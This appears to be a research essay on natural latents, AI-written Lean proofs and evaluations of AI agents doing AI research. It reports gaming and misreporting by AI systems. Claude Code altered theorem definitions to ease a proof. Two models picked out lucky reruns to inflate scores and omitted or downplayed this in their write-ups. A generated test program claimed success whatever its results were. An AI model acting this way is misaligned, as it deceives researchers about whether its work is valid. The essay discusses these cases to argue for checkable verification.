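The proof depends on how strongly different features correlate between views. If ρ is 0.9, a feature that is linear in a hidden variable has a correlation of 0.9. A purely quadratic feature has a correlation of 0.9², or 0.81, and a purely cubic one has 0.9³, or about 0.73. Any nonlinear distortion therefore makes the two representations less alike, so the best representation is linear. A second theorem states that, within a broad class of worlds, this guarantee holds only if the hidden variables are normally distributed.

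A third theorem covers imperfect training. Let δ be the amount by which the similarity part of the objective misses its best value, and ε the amount by which the spread of the representation differs from the target. The mean squared error in recovering the hidden variables is then at most

D + (ε + D)², where D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ)).

With ρ = 0.9 and δ = ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.06. Klindt and colleagues calculated both sides of this inequality for their trained networks. The bound held except for a few small violations, which they attribute to sampling noise.

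They also tested cases where the assumptions hold and cases where they fail. With normally distributed hidden variables, a linear formula recovered more than 99.9 per cent of the variance, even with 1,024 variables. Recovery was best for the normal distribution and declined as they made the distribution more sharply peaked or flatter. They also trained a network on images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. When they drew the joint angles from a normal distribution, the network recovered up to 95 per cent of the variance. When the angles came from an arm carrying out a task, it never recovered more than half. Those movements broke several assumptions at once, so the experiment doesn't show which one mattered most.

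The Lean check is less complete than the one for Lorell's theorem because Klindt and colleagues declared some standard results from the literature as axioms. A reader has to confirm that each is true and correctly stated. The theorems also describe the best possible network, assume that the representation has as many dimensions as the world has hidden variables, and don't establish how much data training needs. Klindt and colleagues write that whether real hidden variables are normally distributed is "unknowable from observations alone".

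LeJEPA doesn't test natural latents either. If the two views are X and Y, the recovered variables are a relabelled copy of the hidden state behind X. They mediate exactly between X and Y, as any copy of X does. But Y determines them only approximately, and because they are continuous, the redundancy error is infinite unless they are rounded.

Still, the paper does several things that research on natural latents has not. Its theorem shows what the best network for a given training objective must represent, which is the kind of result that critics of the natural abstraction hypothesis found missing. The researchers also measured both sides of their inequality in trained networks, and broke the assumptions to see how badly the guarantee would fail. Nobody appears to have done the same for Mediator Determines Redund, although its inequality has only four terms. A network trained on a known process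 would be a good place to start.

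## How much assurance AI-written proofs would add

Language models had a small part in this work before they wrote whole proofs. In October 2025, soon after Harwood and Gillen reported the flaw in the original argument, Wentworth and Lorell proved a narrower replacement lemma with a model's help, mostly in one evening. In the comments on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, one of them said this had slightly raised their estimate of how useful such models were. Ten months later, models had written the entire Lean proof of the conjecture.

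### How the work went

Lorell spent about a month trying different ways to get frontier models to write formal statements and prove them in Lean. Lorell thought the month was well spent and planned to look for methods that take less human time. The announcement gives no figures for cost or failed runs, so the approach's reliability is hard to judge.

Another researcher had tried to do the same thing with Fable and gave up after about three weeks. For the first two weeks the researcher prompted it in the background while doing other work, and Fable reported a result much like Lorell's, with a large constant. The researcher didn't trust this and asked for a Lean version. Another week went by in which the job always needed only a couple more sessions. Fable had by then found and repaired flaws in its argument dozens of times, and the researcher couldn't tell how much of it was real. (Another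 reader joked about Claude reporting, on iteration 1,094, that it still hadn't proved the lemma but had stated the remaining gap more sharply than ever.)

Fable may have had most of a correct proof, but a proof that has needed dozens of repairs is of little use to someone who would have to find the next flaw without help. An almost finished Lean proof isn't much better, because the missing step may be the hard one, or may be false.

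Progress was much faster once one complete proof existed. After others had lowered the upper bound on the constant C to 96, one contributor ran somebody else's Lean files, saw how to improve the bound, and published a rewritten proof that C is below 7. A separate computer proof, which uses exact arithmetic but not Lean, shows that C is above 2, so the upper and lower bounds now differ by a factor of about 3.5.

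If a stochastic latent has an error of ε on each condition, there is now a proof that a deterministic latent exists with a total error of at most 21ε. The failed proof of August 2025 gave a bound of 18ε, so the new guarantee is almost as strong.

The contributors could work this way because none of them had to trust the others or read pages of AI-written argument. Each new proof only had to compile and prove the right statement. Checking a proof in Lean doesn't show why the first one took a month, or why one person got a proof and another didn't. One success and one failure, by different people using different methods, aren't enough to estimate a success rate.

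### Four links

A theorem gives assurance about an AI system only if the proof is valid, the formal statement is the intended one, the premises hold in the system, and the concept the researchers find is the one that matters.

The last condition is easy to overlook. Suppose researchers want to know whether a hospital's AI system represents patients' pain, and they choose the nurses' notes and prescriptions as observables. The natural latent over these may be whether the staff believe a patient is in pain. The system could represent that perfectly and still have no variable for the pain of a patient whom the staff don't believe.

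If each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold, we can multiply the four together. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

| Case | Proof valid | Statement as intended | Premises hold | Right concept | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful hand proof | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| The same proof, checked in Lean | about 1 | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
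| Unchecked AI proof | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| AI-written proof and statement, checked in Lean | about 1 | 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| Careful hand proof, with measurements that support the premises | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.34 |

A successful Lean check of a careful hand proof raises the overall probability from about 0.13 to 0.14. An experiment that raised the probability of the premises from 0.30 to 0.33 would increase it by the same amount.

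Lean adds more assurance when a model wrote the proof. Before the check, nobody would have given Fable's much-repaired argument a 0.9 chance of being valid. If the chance was 0.3, a successful check more than triples the total. Some of this gain disappears if a model also wrote the formal statement and nobody read it closely. *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean* proposes that people write the statements and AI systems supply only the proofs, because no robust tools exist for checking that a statement is faithful. Its author had seen Claude Code change definitions to make a theorem easier to prove. This division of labour works best when the statement is short and the proof is long, as with natural latents.

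The product is the probability that the whole argument is sound, not the probability that its conclusion is true. The August 2025 proof was invalid, but its theorem was true. Similarly, a network may represent a person's concept without meeting the theorem's conditions.

Checking a proof does not, on average, raise the probability that it is valid. If ten proofs each have a 0.9 chance of being valid, we should expect about one to be invalid, and checking helps identify which. Similarly, measuring a system does not, on average, raise the probability that the premises hold in it. If that probability is 0.3, a decisive experiment has a 0.7 chance of showing that the premises fail, which is useful to know before anyone relies on the system.

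### The case for a reliable first link

The calculated gain of one percentage point covers only a single use of a single theorem. It leaves out what researchers do with a proof they wrongly believe before the error is found, so a month's work may be worth more than that gain suggests.

About eight weeks passed before anyone reported the flaw in the August 2025 proof. Wentworth and Lorell had earlier written a paper based on stochastic latents, which they thought was mediocre. Once they believed they had proved the conjecture, they rewrote the paper around deterministic latents because doing so no longer seemed to lose any generality. The new paper's theorems don't depend on the failed proof, but that justification did. Meanwhile, Harwood and Gillen set out to improve the factor of 9 in a lemma that was false for every factor. An attempt to formalize the lemma would have got stuck at the bad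 step, probably before either project began.

An unreliable proof also does more harm as more people build on it. If an argument needs ten results, each with a 0.9 chance of being correct, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are correct is about 0.35. Lean can bring that chance close to 1, provided that the statements are right and fit together. If ten companies rely on the same theorem to argue that their systems are safe, a mistake in its proof undermines all ten arguments, whereas its premises may hold for some systems and not others.

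Resolution, a new nonprofit whose staff include researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, makes a broader case for automating theory. It argues that AI companies' experimental programmes are unlikely to give confidence in advance that training a superintelligent system will go well, and that a more principled approach helps decide which automated research is promising, since "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* adds that theoretical work has more sources of ground truth than experiments that try to improve a metric.

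Replacing experiments with proofs makes sense for questions about every possible distribution, because a thousand more numerical searches like Harwood and Gillen's wouldn't have proved the conjecture. But a proof of the translation theorem can't replace even one measurement of the mediation error in a particular trained network. Resolution plans to fund both theory and experiments, and says that all of its bets could fail.

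*Formally verified autoresearch for theoretical mech interp* proposes a four-month pilot project in which every proof must pass Lean's kernel. This requirement is meant to prevent automated research that looks compelling but is "quietly wrong". The proposal limits this claim to mathematical results, and the pilot aims to find out where the method fails as well as where it works.

For example, in October 2025, when Lorell published the lemma for Jensen–Shannon divergence, a reader asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a program to test it and admitted to not having read the code. The program ends by printing that all the examples verify the theorem, regardless of the results of its calculations. A second program searched for violations but replaced every probability below 10⁻¹⁰ with 10⁻¹⁰, so it could have missed a counterexample like the one that refuted the earlier lemma. These flaws did no harm because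 the new lemma has been proved.

### Research without a proof checker

Machine-learning experiments have no equivalent of Lean's kernel. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training technique. They compared the results with a recent human technique that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Fable's achieved none of it.

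Both write-ups suggested otherwise. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which lets chance make a useless method look better. The transcripts show that both models recognised this would inflate their scores. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 20 runs will beat the average by about 1.9 points even if the method does nothing. Fable's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye concluded that a person would have to check all of such a system's research carefully.

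Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found a different problem. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas of language models and the other about detecting changes in tabular data. The agents had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. They did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but the papers' original authors scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

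The agents' judgment was the weak point. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. Their own AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, but the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of rethinking the research. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results, so honest reporting didn't make up for poor judgment.

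An agent can't make a proof compile in Lean by adding caveats. Once a person has fixed the statement, the proof either compiles or it doesn't, which probably helps explain why models did so much better on natural latents than on these research questions. The comparison is loose, though, because the two evaluations covered three research questions in total. Also, in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the reviewers had already answered the same questions their own way and knew that an AI system had written the papers.

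The models have also improved since, and Owen and Bye call progress exceptionally fast. On their task, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the human technique in training, did better but still didn't fully solve it. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported rapid gains in the abilities that matter for AI research, and found these abilities increasingly hard to measure. However, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that on everyday research work, none of six recent models met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees. Models still judge open-ended questions less well than they write proofs, though that may change.

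### Where the effort goes

If models are much better at work that software can check, researchers will be tempted to give them more of it. The number of theorems could then rise quickly without progress on the empirical questions.

Proofs about natural latents already seem to be advancing faster than experiments. In the months after Lorell's announcement, contributors improved the theorem's constant several times, extended the theorem to many observables, proved a sharper version for binary variables, and opened a prediction market on how low the constant would go. Measurements on trained networks appear not to have advanced over the same period.

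One of the most active contributors remarked on how many tokens they had spent on the problem, though they didn't think it particularly important to the wider research programme. They had enjoyed it as an unusually tricky piece of formal mathematics. Another reader had been running models on the conjecture to use up a weekly allowance before it reset.

These remarks also suggest that the work used few resources. The first contributor had spent little of their own time, and the second reader's allowance would otherwise have gone unused. Checkable work does harm only if it takes people or money away from measurement, and there is no evidence that it has done so here. The risk is greater for a large organisation that judges its automated research by how many results pass a checker.

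Mathematicians have a similar worry about their field. Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published a declaration in which 25 Fields medallists call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until students could learn them. The medallists fear that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could destroy this process. Earlier that year, in the Simons Foundation's *AI Will Be Top of Mind at ICM, Math's Biggest Conference* (2026), Tao urged mathematicians to keep all of their field's goals in view, "not just the ones that can be efficiently resolved by computers".

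Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind disagrees. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Nguyen accepts that understanding gives mathematics its value, but argues that people's idea of understanding has changed before. The classification of finite simple groups already fills thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Interpreting what an AI system produces may take many people, as it does with some human proofs.

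The history of Lorell's theorem partly supports each side. Models settled the conjecture without anyone learning why it is true, which is the outcome the medallists describe. But people didn't then lose interest. The proof that C is below 7 is a single rewritten argument with a blueprint, an outline that helps human readers follow the Lean files. And a bare true-or-false answer is worth more in alignment than in most of pure mathematics, because part of the aim is a guarantee.

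Some of the theorem-proving also helped with the empirical question. Lowering C from 96 to 7 extends the guarantee to yes-or-no labels that are wrong up to about one time in 50, so more systems can meet the premises. But lowering C further can add little more, because C must stay above 2.

Parts of the measurement could be made checkable too. For example, agents could compete to build the predictor that gives the lowest upper bound on a redundancy error. The testers would need to hold back fresh data for the final score, or an agent could pick out lucky runs, as Sol and Fable did. Choosing which observables and concept to study would still take judgment, which the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues lacked.

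### How much this theorem matters

Wentworth and Lorell expected a great deal from the theorem, and so did at least one reader. That reader had found the previous published results disappointing and welcomed the apparent proof of August 2025 as the first sign that progress on the core ideas was possible.

However, the contributor who doubts the theorem's importance has a good case. Neither Mediator Determines Redund nor the translation theorem ever depended on this theorem. Someone who already has a candidate for a deterministic latent can measure its errors directly. The theorem is most useful to someone who has found a good stochastic latent and wants to know whether a deterministic one is worth looking for, and nobody has yet published such a case from real data.

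People who think theory must come first would not be troubled by this. Wentworth, who wants a general theory of agency before any attempt to apply it, said in 2025 that AI systems might eventually speed up the research, but that this possibility barely affected current decisions. On this view, an experimenter who lacks the right theory doesn't know what to measure, and Wentworth and Lorell's unsuccessful image editor is a fair example.

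That argument was stronger before the theory had definite quantities. The three errors now have exact definitions, and an experimenter can bound at least some of them in a small network trained on a known process. The theory still doesn't supply a way to choose the observables in a large network. Automated proof could save years if that choice has to come from further theorems, but it will help little if people have to learn by trying many choices and seeing which ones work.
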